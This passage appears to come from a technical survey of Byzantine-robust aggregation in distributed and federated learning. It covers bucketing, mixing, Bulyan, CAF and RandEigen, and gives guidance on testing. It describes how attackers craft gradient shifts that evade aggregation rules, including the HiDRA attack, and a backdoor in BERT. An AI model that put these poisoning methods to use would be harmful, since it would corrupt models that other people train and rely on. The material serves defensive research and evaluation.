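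They tested both methods on a simple income classifier with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, under four attacks. Both outperformed earlier methods, and the variance-reduced one converged faster. Neither removes the floor caused by data heterogeneity, which they bound at 32κG², where G² again measures how much the workers' true gradients differ.

Variance reduction can also help when only some workers take part in each round. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server samples five workers per round, attackers form a majority of the sample in about one round in 27, and no aggregation rule is robust in such a round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) solves this by clipping the differences between successive gradients. Honest workers' differences are small when the model takes a small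 step, so a tight clipping limit can restrict what a malicious majority does in one round while barely affecting honest workers.

### Mixing vectors before aggregation

Averaging over time cannot remove the differences between workers that hold different data. Averaging across workers can, and it also reduces sampling noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a simple version called bucketing in 2022:

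1. Shuffle the n vectors at random and split them into buckets of s vectors each.
2. Average the vectors in each bucket.
3. Apply the robust rule to the n/s averages.

The averages of buckets that contain only honest vectors have about 1/s of the original spread. But a single false vector contaminates its whole bucket, so the rule may face f Byzantine vectors among n/s instead of among n. There must be more than 2f buckets, which limits s to less than n/(2f). The new coefficient is approximately

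κ(n/s, f)/s

where κ(n/s, f) is the rule's coefficient for n/s workers. It limits the expected error over the random shuffles, so a single unlucky shuffle can do worse.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, uses distances instead of chance:

1. For each vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
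3. Apply the robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the earlier example, 12 honest workers send 1, while eight honest workers and five attackers send 0. Krum outputs 0, but the honest average is 0.6. Mixing replaces each 0 with the average of thirteen 0s and seven 1s, which is 0.35, and each 1 with the average of twelve 1s and eight 0s, which is 0.6. Krum then outputs 0.35, and its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.0625.

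Mixing gives any rule with coefficient κ a new coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (1 + κ)

The proof compares each honest worker's mixed vector with the honest average. They differ only because the mixed vector may include up to f Byzantine vectors and leave out as many honest ones. Every vector it includes is at least as close to the worker's own vector as every vector it leaves out, so the distances between honest vectors bound the error. On average over the honest workers, the squared error of a mixed vector is at most 8f/(n − f) times the honest spread. The aggregation rule applied after mixing can multiply this bound by at most 1 + κ.

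The table shows both methods applied to Krum with 100 workers. The bucketing figures are bounds on the expected error and include the small loss from honest vectors that share a bucket with a false one.

| f | Krum alone | Buckets of 2 | Nearest-neighbour mixing | No rule can be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 0.33 |

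Both methods help when there are few attackers, which is where Krum alone is most wasteful. Larger buckets help further in that case, and with f = 5, buckets of five lower the bound to 1.8. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, both bounds are worse than Krum's own. For nearest-neighbour mixing, this may only reflect a loose proof, since mixing reduced the error nearly sixfold in the example above, which also has one Byzantine worker in five. For bucketing, the problem is real because pairing the vectors can raise the share of contaminated inputs from 20% to 40%.

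Bucketing adds almost no computation and reduces the number of later distance calculations, since fewer vectors remain. Nearest-neighbour mixing needs the distances between all pairs of vectors, which Krum computes anyway. The server can compute the distances between the mixed vectors from these n² distances, so it only has to average the n − f neighbours of the vector that Krum selects.

Lower coefficients matter most when workers hold very different data. In the parabola problem with sorted data, suppose five of 100 workers are Byzantine and each honest worker holds an equal slice of the range from −1 to 1. With full batches, Krum's guarantee is only that the model settles within |x| ≤ 1.4, which rules out no model in the range. The limit is 1.0 with nearest-neighbour mixing and about 0.8 with buckets of five.

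## Why the number of parameters matters

The variance conditions and error floors so far all depend on the total variance σ², which sums the noise over all parameters. A rule that limits only the total distance between vectors lets attackers choose how to divide that distance among the parameters, and this choice matters a great deal in a large model.

### A factor of √d

If the noise has standard deviation s in each of the d parameters, the total variance is σ² = d·s², so σ = √d·s. Consider a false vector that matches the true gradient g in every parameter except one, where it is off by σ. Its average squared distance from an honest vector is 2σ², the same as between two honest vectors, but its error in that one parameter is √d times the noise's standard deviation.

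For a model with one million parameters, √d is 1,000. With 25 workers and f = 5, Krum accepts a false vector up to 1.25σ from g, which allows an error of 1,250 standard deviations in one parameter. Anyone who looked at that parameter alone would spot the error, but it adds no more to the total distance than ordinary noise spread over a million parameters.

Adding parameters does not by itself make the variance condition harder to meet, because ‖g‖² is a sum over the parameters, just as the total variance is. The measured variance-to-norm ratio already takes both sums into account. Papers that define σ per parameter, as Xie and colleagues do, write Krum's condition with √d·σ on one side, but this √d does not mean that larger models need less noisy gradients. The damage an attacker can do to a run that meets the condition changes with d.

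For example, suppose the ratio is 0.1, below the 0.12 limit from the shorter argument, and the one million entries of g are the same size. Krum then accepts a shift of 1.25 · √0.1 ≈ 0.4 gradient lengths, or about 400 times the size of one entry. If the attackers put the whole shift into one parameter, Krum's output is still within 22 degrees of g, so the direction guarantee holds comfortably. But that parameter moves about 400 times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

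### The single-coordinate attack and Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues based an attack on this in their 2018 paper on the "hidden vulnerability" of these rules. The attackers compute the average of the honest gradients, add a large number to one coordinate, and all send the result. They make the number as large as they can while the server's rule still accepts the gradient.

The attack works because the loss of a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero, and some of them correspond to useless models. One extreme weight can push training towards such a point. The 2017 theorem guarantees only that the gradient goes to zero, so a run can meet this guarantee and still produce a bad model. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack severely damaged models trained with the existing rules.

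Their answer was Bulyan, which runs in two stages:

1. Run Krum, or another such rule, on the received vectors. Move the selected vector to a separate set, and repeat with the remaining ones until the set contains n − 2f vectors.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the n − 2f values in the set, and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

With 25 workers and f = 5, the first stage keeps 15 vectors, and the second averages the five values closest to the median for each parameter. At most five of the 15 values are false, so the median lies between two honest values. The second stage also discards at least five honest values, and any false value it keeps is at least as close to the median as those are. The attackers can therefore shift a single parameter by only a few standard deviations, instead of 1,250.

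With n ≥ 4f + 3, the set contains at least 2f + 3 vectors, enough for honest values to surround the median in every parameter. Bulyan therefore tolerates Byzantine workers only when they make up less than a quarter of the total, while Krum tolerates almost half. Bulyan's computation is of the same order as Krum's, n²·d, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them each time it removes a vector.

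Bulyan also discards many honest values, which makes its output noisier than an average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Multi-Bulyan, a variant that averages more of the gradients. They proved that its speed relative to plain averaging is (n − f)/n, or 80% with five attackers among 25 workers.

Bulyan limits the error in each parameter, but it limits the total error less well. If the attackers shift all d parameters by one standard deviation s, the total shift is √d·s, which again equals σ. *A Little Is Enough* used this kind of shift against Bulyan. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have the same limitation.

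### False values spread across workers

So far, only Byzantine workers have sent false values. But faulty memory or network hardware could corrupt a few numbers in every worker's vector. Xie and colleagues prove in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that no rule that returns one of the received vectors can withstand this, even if only one value per parameter is false.

Suppose there are 20 workers and one million parameters, and a fault changes the first entry of worker 1's vector, the second entry of worker 2's vector, and so on up to worker 20. Only 20 of the 20 million received numbers are false, but every vector contains one of them, and it may be arbitrarily large. Whichever vector Krum selects, the update contains a false value. Multi-Krum averages several vectors, which only divides each false value by the number of vectors averaged.

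Coordinate-wise rules handle this easily, since 19 of the 20 values for each parameter are correct. Bulyan's second stage should also work, because any 15 vectors it receives contain at most f incorrect values per parameter.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, tested aggregation rules against bit flips with 20 workers. For each of the first 1,000 parameters, they flipped four bits in the number that one worker sent. The trimmed mean withstood the test, as did their own rule, Phocas, which averages the values closest to the trimmed mean. Krum and Multi-Krum failed, even though the test corrupted only one value in 20 for each affected parameter. Checksums on the messages would catch bit flips in transit, but not those that occur inside a worker's chip before it sends the vector.

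### Measuring variance in one direction

Attackers can concentrate their shift in one parameter under distance-based rules, or spread it over all parameters under coordinate-wise rules. A stronger rule would limit the error in every direction, including directions that combine many parameters.

The variance of honest gradients along a unit vector u is the expected value of ⟨G − g, u⟩². The gradients' covariance matrix gives this variance for every u, and its largest eigenvalue λ, also called its spectral norm, is the variance in the noisiest direction. The total variance σ² is the sum of the variances in d perpendicular directions, so λ is only σ²/d if the noise is equal in every direction.

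Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a rule called CAF (covariance bound-agnostic filter). For any group S of n − f vectors with average x̄_S,

‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ·λ_S, with κ = (6f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

where λ_S is the variance of the vectors in S along their noisiest direction. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness has the total spread of S in place of λ_S. The total can be up to d times larger, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) accordingly describes an improvement of up to √d in distance when the noise is nearly equal in all directions.

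In practice, the number of workers limits this improvement. With 25 workers and f = 5, the deviations of the 20 honest vectors from their average span at most 19 perpendicular directions, however many parameters the model has, so the noisiest direction contains at least 1/19 of the total spread. Here κ is about 2.7, so the bound on the squared error ranges from 0.14 times the spread, if the noise is equal in all 19 directions, to 2.7 times the spread, if all the noise is in one direction. Multi-Krum's proven bound is 4.4 times the spread.

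At best, then, CAF's guarantee tolerates a variance-to-norm ratio of about 7, against 0.23 for Multi-Krum. This is a large gain, but a factor of about 30 rather than a million. Allouah and colleagues' own analysis of noise added for privacy shows the same limit, since replacing CAF with the trimmed mean makes the error n times worse, not d times. Real gradient noise often lies mostly in a few directions, which reduces the gain further. An operator can check whether this applies by measuring λ in a trusted run.

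### How filtering works

Filtering works because attackers must shift their vectors in similar directions to move the average far. Suppose five of 25 workers are attackers, and the honest workers' noise is spread equally across many parameters. The attackers all send g plus the same shift of 1.25σ, the largest that Krum accepts. The 20 honest errors point in nearly perpendicular directions, so each contributes a variance of about σ²/25 = 0.04σ² along its own direction. The five false vectors share one direction, where the variance is 0.2 · 0.8 · (1.25σ)² = 0.25σ². This is about six times as large, so the attackers' direction stands out.

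CAF finds and removes such vectors as follows:

1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average, and find the direction in which the weighted vectors vary most.
3. Measure each vector's squared distance from the average along that direction only.
4. Reduce the weights in proportion to these squared distances, so that the farthest vector's weight becomes zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total weight falls below n − 2f. Return the weighted average from the round with the lowest variance in its noisiest direction.

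In the example, the first round removes all five false vectors and lowers the honest weights by about 6%. To avoid standing out, the attackers would have to reduce their shift to about 0.5σ, which would move the average of all 25 vectors by only 0.1σ. Krum's output, by comparison, would move by the full 1.25σ.

CAF needs only an upper bound f on the number of attackers. Older filters also need a threshold, because they remove vectors until the largest variance is below a fixed multiple of the variance among honest vectors. The operator must estimate that honest variance from clean data. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) applied such a filter to training and proved an error bound for it, under the stricter assumption that the gradient noise has tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

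CAF spends most of its computation finding the direction in which the received vectors vary most. The covariance matrix has d² entries, which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters. CAF avoids building this matrix by using the power method, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the received vectors until it converges to the direction of greatest variance. The total computation is on the order of f·n·d·log d.

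Allouah and colleagues tested CAF with differential privacy noise, which is equally strong in all directions and so suits the method well. On MNIST, with 5 of 15 workers sending gradients from wrongly labelled images, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached little more than 50% at best.

### An attack on filters that work in chunks

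Other implementations cut the vectors into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that this brings back the dependence on d. Their attack, HiDRA, places all the false vectors on the opposite side of the honest average from the gradient's direction, at a distance that keeps the variance just below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

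If a fifth of the workers attack and the threshold is 4.5 times the honest variance, the attackers can shift the average within one chunk by only about one standard deviation of the noise in the chunk's noisiest direction. But they can do this in every chunk, and the squared shifts add up. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, so the total shift is √320 ≈ 18 standard deviations.

Choudhary and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The HiDRA attack lowered accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Older attacks barely affected the same filter. When the attackers could see only their own gradients, HiDRA lowered accuracy on the three datasets by 86, 65 and 26 points, respectively.

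They argue that the bottleneck is fundamental, because any fast rule with such a strong guarantee would also give a fast way of finding the noisiest direction for certain sets of vectors. The bottleneck matters less when there are few workers. The noisiest direction is a combination of the received deviations, so the server can find it exactly from a table of the n² inner products between vectors. Computing this table takes about as much work as computing Krum's distances. At the scale of their experiments, it would take about 3 billion operations, compared with about 320 billion for each round of filtering in chunks, so a server with 100 workers does not need chunks.

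### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, designed a filter called RandEigen that does not use chunks or a threshold. It works as follows:

1. Compress each vector to about 100·ln d numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves distances. For a million parameters, that is about 1,400 numbers.
2. Find the noisiest direction of the compressed vectors with the power method.
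3. Remove vectors at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the average along this direction. The farthest vector always goes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds. Stop earlier after 2f rounds, or if no more than n − 5f vectors remain.
5. Average the original, uncompressed versions of the remaining vectors.

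The experiments tested RandEigen with 20% of workers attacking. The image classifiers had about 260,000 parameters and were trained by 100 workers. The language model BERT had about 134 million parameters and was trained by 20 workers to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 94.5% | 81.1% | 94.5% |
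| Averaging, HiDRA | 10.0% | 8.8% | 44.8% |
| Filtering in chunks, HiDRA | 9.8% | 10.1% | 43.7% |
| RandEigen, HiDRA | 93.4% | 76.8% | 92.7% |

RandEigen also cut the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% under plain averaging to 6.6%. For the image classifiers, RandEigen's aggregation took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per step, while filtering in chunks took 32 to 42 seconds and averaging took less than 0.01 seconds.

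Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first rule with a guarantee that does not depend on d and a running time nearly proportional to n·d. Choudhary and colleagues had already listed two theoretical algorithms with similar running times, but one relies on a solver that does not exist in practice for large models and the other needs extra information about the attack. RandEigen's speed matters mainly when there are many vectors. Compressing a million-parameter vector to 1,400 numbers takes more computation than comparing it with 99 others, and the table of inner products takes less computation when there are fewer than about 1,400 workers.

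The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the performance seen in the experiments. It covers runs in which at most one worker in 12 is Byzantine, and it assumes that removing a few honest vectors does not move their average much. Under these conditions, the expected error is at most √20 · (2n/f + 2) times the standard deviation in the noisiest direction. With n = 96 workers, f = 8 of them Byzantine, this factor is 116, while CAF's is 0.8. The factor grows as attackers become rarer, reaching about 900 when one worker in 100 is Byzantine.

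Krum's proven bound is lower than RandEigen's in this setting. The squared factor in RandEigen's bound is about 13,500. Since 88 honest vectors vary in at most 87 directions, RandEigen's bound on the squared error is at least 13,500/87 ≈ 155 times the total honest spread, while Krum's is 6.4 times. RandEigen's bound can be lower than Krum's only with more than about 2,100 honest workers. RandEigen's high bound probably reflects a loose proof rather than a bad rule, but an operator who wants a proven guarantee should choose CAF.

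### Can attackers beat the newer filters?

Lee and colleagues did not test RandEigen against an attack designed for its stopping rule, which is an important gap. HiDRA, which they did test, targets a fixed threshold, and RandEigen has none. An attack on the stopping rule would try to make the largest variance settle while false vectors remain. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen, calls the rule a heuristic. Lee and colleagues' experiments also used 20% attackers, which makes n − 5f zero, so the safeguard against removing too many vectors had no effect.

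Attackers can also exploit compression. *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a rule that clusters compressed gradients and filters out the suspicious ones, and also describes an attack on it. The attackers run the server's compression themselves, then craft vectors that look honest after compression but contain a harmful shift in the original parameters. RandEigen should be harder to attack this way because it compresses with a random matrix, which its threat model assumes attackers cannot see. The server therefore has to keep the matrix secret until all the vectors have arrived. If it reuses a matrix that attackers know, they can hide a shift of any size in the directions that the compression erases.

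## Running and reading accuracy tests

RandEigen did well in tests that included no attack on its stopping rule. Such gaps in testing are common. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences for federated learning. About 40% of them used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, about 30% used only MNIST, and about half gave all participants similar data. A rule's published accuracy therefore poorly predicts its accuracy in another run, so an operator should first test the rule in a small simulation.

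### Four runs to separate three losses

A model trained with a robust rule can lose accuracy in three ways. Attackers do damage, the rule discards honest work even when nobody attacks, and countermeasures such as large batches leave fewer training steps. Four runs separate these losses:

1. Averaging with the usual training recipe and no attackers
2. Averaging with the countermeasures and no attackers
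3. The robust rule with the countermeasures and no attackers
4. The robust rule with the countermeasures, under attack

The drop in accuracy from run 1 to run 2 is due to the countermeasures, the drop from run 2 to run 3 to the rule, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 to the attack. In tests by Yang and colleagues, for example, one attacker lowered Krum's accuracy by only half a point with batches of 512 images, but moving to such large batches had already lowered it by about 5 points. Anyone who saw only the half point would think the protection barely reduced accuracy.

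The aggregation rule itself can cause the largest loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simulated participants who held uneven mixes of the ten classes. In each round the server picked 25 participants, who trained with batches of eight images. The table gives the accuracy without any attack.

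| Rule | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum lost 40 points of accuracy even with no attackers. Each participant held about 50 images, and Krum based every update on one participant's images, while Multi-Krum averaged updates from many participants. In Yang and colleagues' tests with eight workers and no attackers, Krum was at most about two points behind the geometric median, so the accuracy a rule loses depends heavily on the setting.

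Shejwalkar and colleagues measure an attack's impact as the drop in accuracy from a run without attackers. By this measure, a rule that scores 46.9% with and without attackers looks perfectly robust. Comparing it with averaging, as in run 2, shows that the rule has low accuracy even without attackers.

Clean baselines also matter after deployment. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attack might lower a model's accuracy from 85% to around 80% without anyone noticing, because the company running the service never learns that 85% was possible.

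### The declared and the actual number of attackers

Simulations usually set f to the exact number of attackers. The operator of a real run has to guess that number, so a test should also include runs with more and fewer attackers than the declared f.

The number of attackers can change from round to round when the server samples its workers. Suppose a fifth of a large population is malicious, the server picks 25 participants per round, and the operator declares f = 5. The average round has five attackers, but 38% of rounds have six or more. With f = 10, less than 1% of rounds have more attackers than declared. But in a round with ten attackers, Krum can then select a reversed gradient once the variance-to-norm ratio exceeds 0.18, compared with 0.64 when f and the number of attackers are both five. A simulation with exactly five attackers in every round would show neither problem.

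A rule can also pass a test with too many attackers because of how those attackers behave. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes a test with four participants, two of them attacking together, and Krum set to f = 1. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean collapsed, but Krum did not. With n = 4 and f = 1, each Krum score covers only one neighbour. Two attackers who sent the same vector would each score zero, and Krum would always choose their vector over honest vectors that differ from one another. The simulated attackers therefore presumably sent different vectors. The paper rightly treats the result as a stress test outside Krum's assumptions.

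*Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) proposes versions of Krum that estimate f from the received vectors. The operator no longer has to guess f, but tests have to include attackers who try to distort the estimate.

### Several attacks, each at its most harmful strength

The strongest attack on one task may be weak on another. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the FLPoison benchmark and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two data sets, with two training algorithms and with even and uneven data, making 2,040 settings in all. On MNIST, the most damaging attacks that alter the gradients directly were *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation and Min-Sum. On CIFAR-10, they were random noise, reversed gradients, and an attack that searches for a harmful vector the server's rule will accept.

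These rankings cover all 17 defences, so they do not show which attack is worst for any particular rule. Zhang and colleagues note that Krum and Multi-Krum can handle random noise and reversed gradients well. Someone who followed the CIFAR-10 ranking and tested Krum only with noise would conclude that it was safe.

Attack strength matters as much as the choice of attack. FLPoison sets the shift in *A Little Is Enough* with the formula from the conference version of that paper. This is a weak test of Krum, which accepts much larger shifts. A tester should increase the shift until the rule starts rejecting it and report the lowest accuracy observed.

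Tuning the direction of the attack also helps the attacker. Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with very uneven data. An attack that pushed every parameter against the sign of its honest average left accuracy at 59%, while the tuned attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left it at 51%.

Accuracy averaged over several attacks can hide low accuracy under one of them. Konstantinidis and colleagues report a 25% advantage in CIFAR-10 accuracy for their defence, averaged over strong and weak scenarios. In the strong scenarios, the attackers know the defence, and the set of attackers can change at every step. In the weak ones, the attackers are a random group that changes only every few steps. A real attacker will choose the scenario that works best for them, so an operator needs to know the lowest accuracy, measured both with a fixed set of attackers and with a changing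 one.

### The batch size, training recipe and data of the real run

A pilot with unrealistically large batches makes a rule look safer than it is, as Yang and colleagues' results for Krum showed. A pilot with a smaller model should match the real run's variance-to-norm ratio instead of its batch size, because the ratio determines which false vectors the rule accepts.

The training recipe can change the result just as much. In federated averaging, each participant trains for several steps and sends the total change in the model, so training needs fewer rounds than when participants send single gradients. Khan and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST with the trimmed mean. In an earlier study, participants sent single gradients for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With well-tuned federated averaging for 50 rounds, the same attack lowered it only from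 98% to 96%. They attribute the difference to the attackers having less time, so a tester who used the slower recipe would wrongly blame the trimmed mean for the larger loss.

Tests on easy datasets can hide an aggregation rule's weaknesses. In the same study, the attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by one or two points on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the participants malicious in both cases.

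How the tester divides the data also matters. Khan and colleagues compared two common ways of giving participants uneven data. One sorts participants into groups whose members have similar data, and the other gives each participant a different random mix. At the most uneven setting of each on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was similar without an attack (84% and 86%), but under attack it was 75% with the groups and 59% with the random mixes. Both settings count as "uneven data" in a paper's summary, but the random mixes look more like real federated data.

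### Repeated runs, and best versus final accuracy

Training results vary with the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. A comparison based on single runs may therefore reflect luck. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* reports that Krum's error varied widely between seeds under attacks meant to damage the whole model. This is plausible because Krum returns a single worker's vector, and a small change can make it choose a different worker.

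*LiBRA* (2026) gives standard deviations for Krum and Multi-Krum in three settings where attackers flip the labels of their training data.

| Rule | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 87.7 ± 0.3% | 71.9 ± 0.7% | 69.8 ± 0.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.0 ± 0.2% | 76.7 ± 0.4% | 77.5 ± 0.5% |

Multi-Krum's lead of 1.4 to 7.7 points is much larger than the variation between runs. With a two-point gap in the third setting, a single run of each rule would not have been enough to tell which was better, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about one point. Label flipping is a weak attack, so the table mostly shows how the rules differ in ordinary training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) follows good practice by showing the average and standard deviation of five runs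 at every stage of training.

The choice between best and final accuracy can reverse a conclusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best accuracy in any round and conclude that plain averaging is highly robust when few participants are malicious, which contradicts the proof that one attacker can control the average. Their main test on handwritten characters had 34,000 participants, with 50 selected in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% are malicious, the server selects a malicious participant two or three times in the whole run. They write that one selection is enough to ruin the model, because the attacker can send a vector scaled by 10²⁰.

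The two claims are compatible if the model trained successfully before the first malicious vector arrived and the tester recorded the accuracy from that period. In that case, the final accuracy could have been far lower. The size of the loss is also unclear, since the paper's introduction reports a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%, while its results section reports a loss of about 2 points.

Best accuracy is still useful to an operator who saves copies of the model and tests them on trusted data. Without such data, the operator cannot tell which copy is best, so final accuracy is the relevant figure. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, warn that the final round can also be misleading, because an attack's success may rise and fall during training. It is safest to plot accuracy for the whole run and report both best and final accuracy.

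### Language models and other gaps in the evidence

The large benchmarks cover mostly small image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the production study used similar image models plus a small network trained on customers' purchases. Neither gives much evidence of how Krum or Multi-Krum would perform when training a large language model.

Khan and colleagues tested a language task using posts by about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, each treated as one participant. They used a recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, tiny by current standards. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server picked 50 participants, who trained with batches of 16. The attack badly degraded plain averaging when 20% of participants were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were.

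That result is due more to the attack than to averaging. With 2% malicious participants, about 64% of rounds include at least one of them, and a single enormous vector would have dominated the average in any of those rounds. The test also did not include Krum or Multi-Krum.

Researchers have started to study attacks on the fine-tuning of large language models. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), participants leave a pretrained model unchanged and train small additional matrices, a method called LoRA. A distance-based rule would compare much shorter vectors in this setting. The noise in these vectors may differ from that in full gradients, so an operator would have to measure it.

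Tests with very many participants are also rare. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for up to a million participants, but that system aggregates with an approximate coordinate-wise median, and its main advantage over earlier systems is lower communication. It therefore provides little evidence about distance-based rules at that scale.

### What share of attackers is plausible?

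Most attack papers assume that 20% to 50% of workers are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom had designed the tuned attacks described earlier, argue that this is unrealistic for federated learning on phones. A keyboard app may have a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. To change the vectors a phone sends, the attacker must either break into it or buy a phone for about $25 and modify it. Anyone who controls that many phones could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of phones a realistic upper limit for attackers who alter vectors, and 0.1% for those who only corrupt the data on a phone.

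At these shares, the tested attacks lowered the accuracy of Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding by at most one point. Norm-bounding shortens overly long vectors and then averages, so it needs little more computation than averaging alone. In runs of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious participants, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were also unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than five points.

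However, these tests hardly challenge the rules. With 25 participants per round and 0.1% of participants malicious, only about one round in 40 includes an attacker. Real systems may select up to 5,000 participants per round, according to the study. About 39% of rounds that size would include an attacker if 0.01% of participants were malicious, and almost all would at 0.1%. Robust rules should cope with so few attackers in a large round, but plain averaging would be exposed to attackers far more often than in the simulations.

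Chen and colleagues make a related argument about attackers who must act in several rounds in a row. They calculate that if the server picks 10% of participants each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds is 0.001%, but this is the chance that one particular participant is picked every time. If ten of 100 participants cooperate, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with plain averaging, several attacks that looked strong under idealised conditions became unstable or ineffective under practical ones.

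Companies seem to share the sceptics' view. Of 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only Flower and the platforms from IBM and Alibaba offer Krum, and most offer no robust rule.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered vectors an impractical threat when hospitals or banks train a model together, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. Parsa and colleagues, who also have hospitals and banks in mind, include a test with 200 participants, 40% of them malicious, which would mean 80 hostile institutions.

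Large shares of faulty or malicious workers are more plausible in other settings. In a cluster of 25 workers, one broken machine is 4%. The open training run by Avraham and colleagues had 330 machines, so an attacker with 33 machines would have controlled a tenth of it. The production study assumes that the operator prevents attackers from creating fake accounts in bulk, which is difficult in runs that admit strangers. Failures can also be accidental, and a single software bug could affect every participant that installed the same update.

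The sensible share of Byzantine workers to test therefore depends on who can join and how many workers take part in each round. An operator of a phone network could start with 0.1%, while an open training run with a few hundred machines needs tests at 10% or more.

### Can attackers see honest gradients?

The original threat model allows attackers to see every honest vector before sending their own. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical in federated learning because an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might then miss the server's deadline.

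Attackers can often do without seeing every vector by estimating the honest average from their own data. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests against Krum, the estimate worked almost as well as full access on one network, but clearly less well on a larger one. Larger batches improve the estimate, but it is worse when there are few attackers or when participants hold very different data.

Some systems do expose honest vectors. Touat and colleagues note that participants in decentralised training can see one another's updates because they exchange them directly instead of through a server. Encryption can hide the updates, but Krum needs the distances between individual vectors, so the system must compute these under encryption, which is computationally demanding.

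A test should include attackers who see the honest vectors and attackers who use only their own data. If the rule withstands only the second kind, its protection depends on keeping the honest vectors secret.
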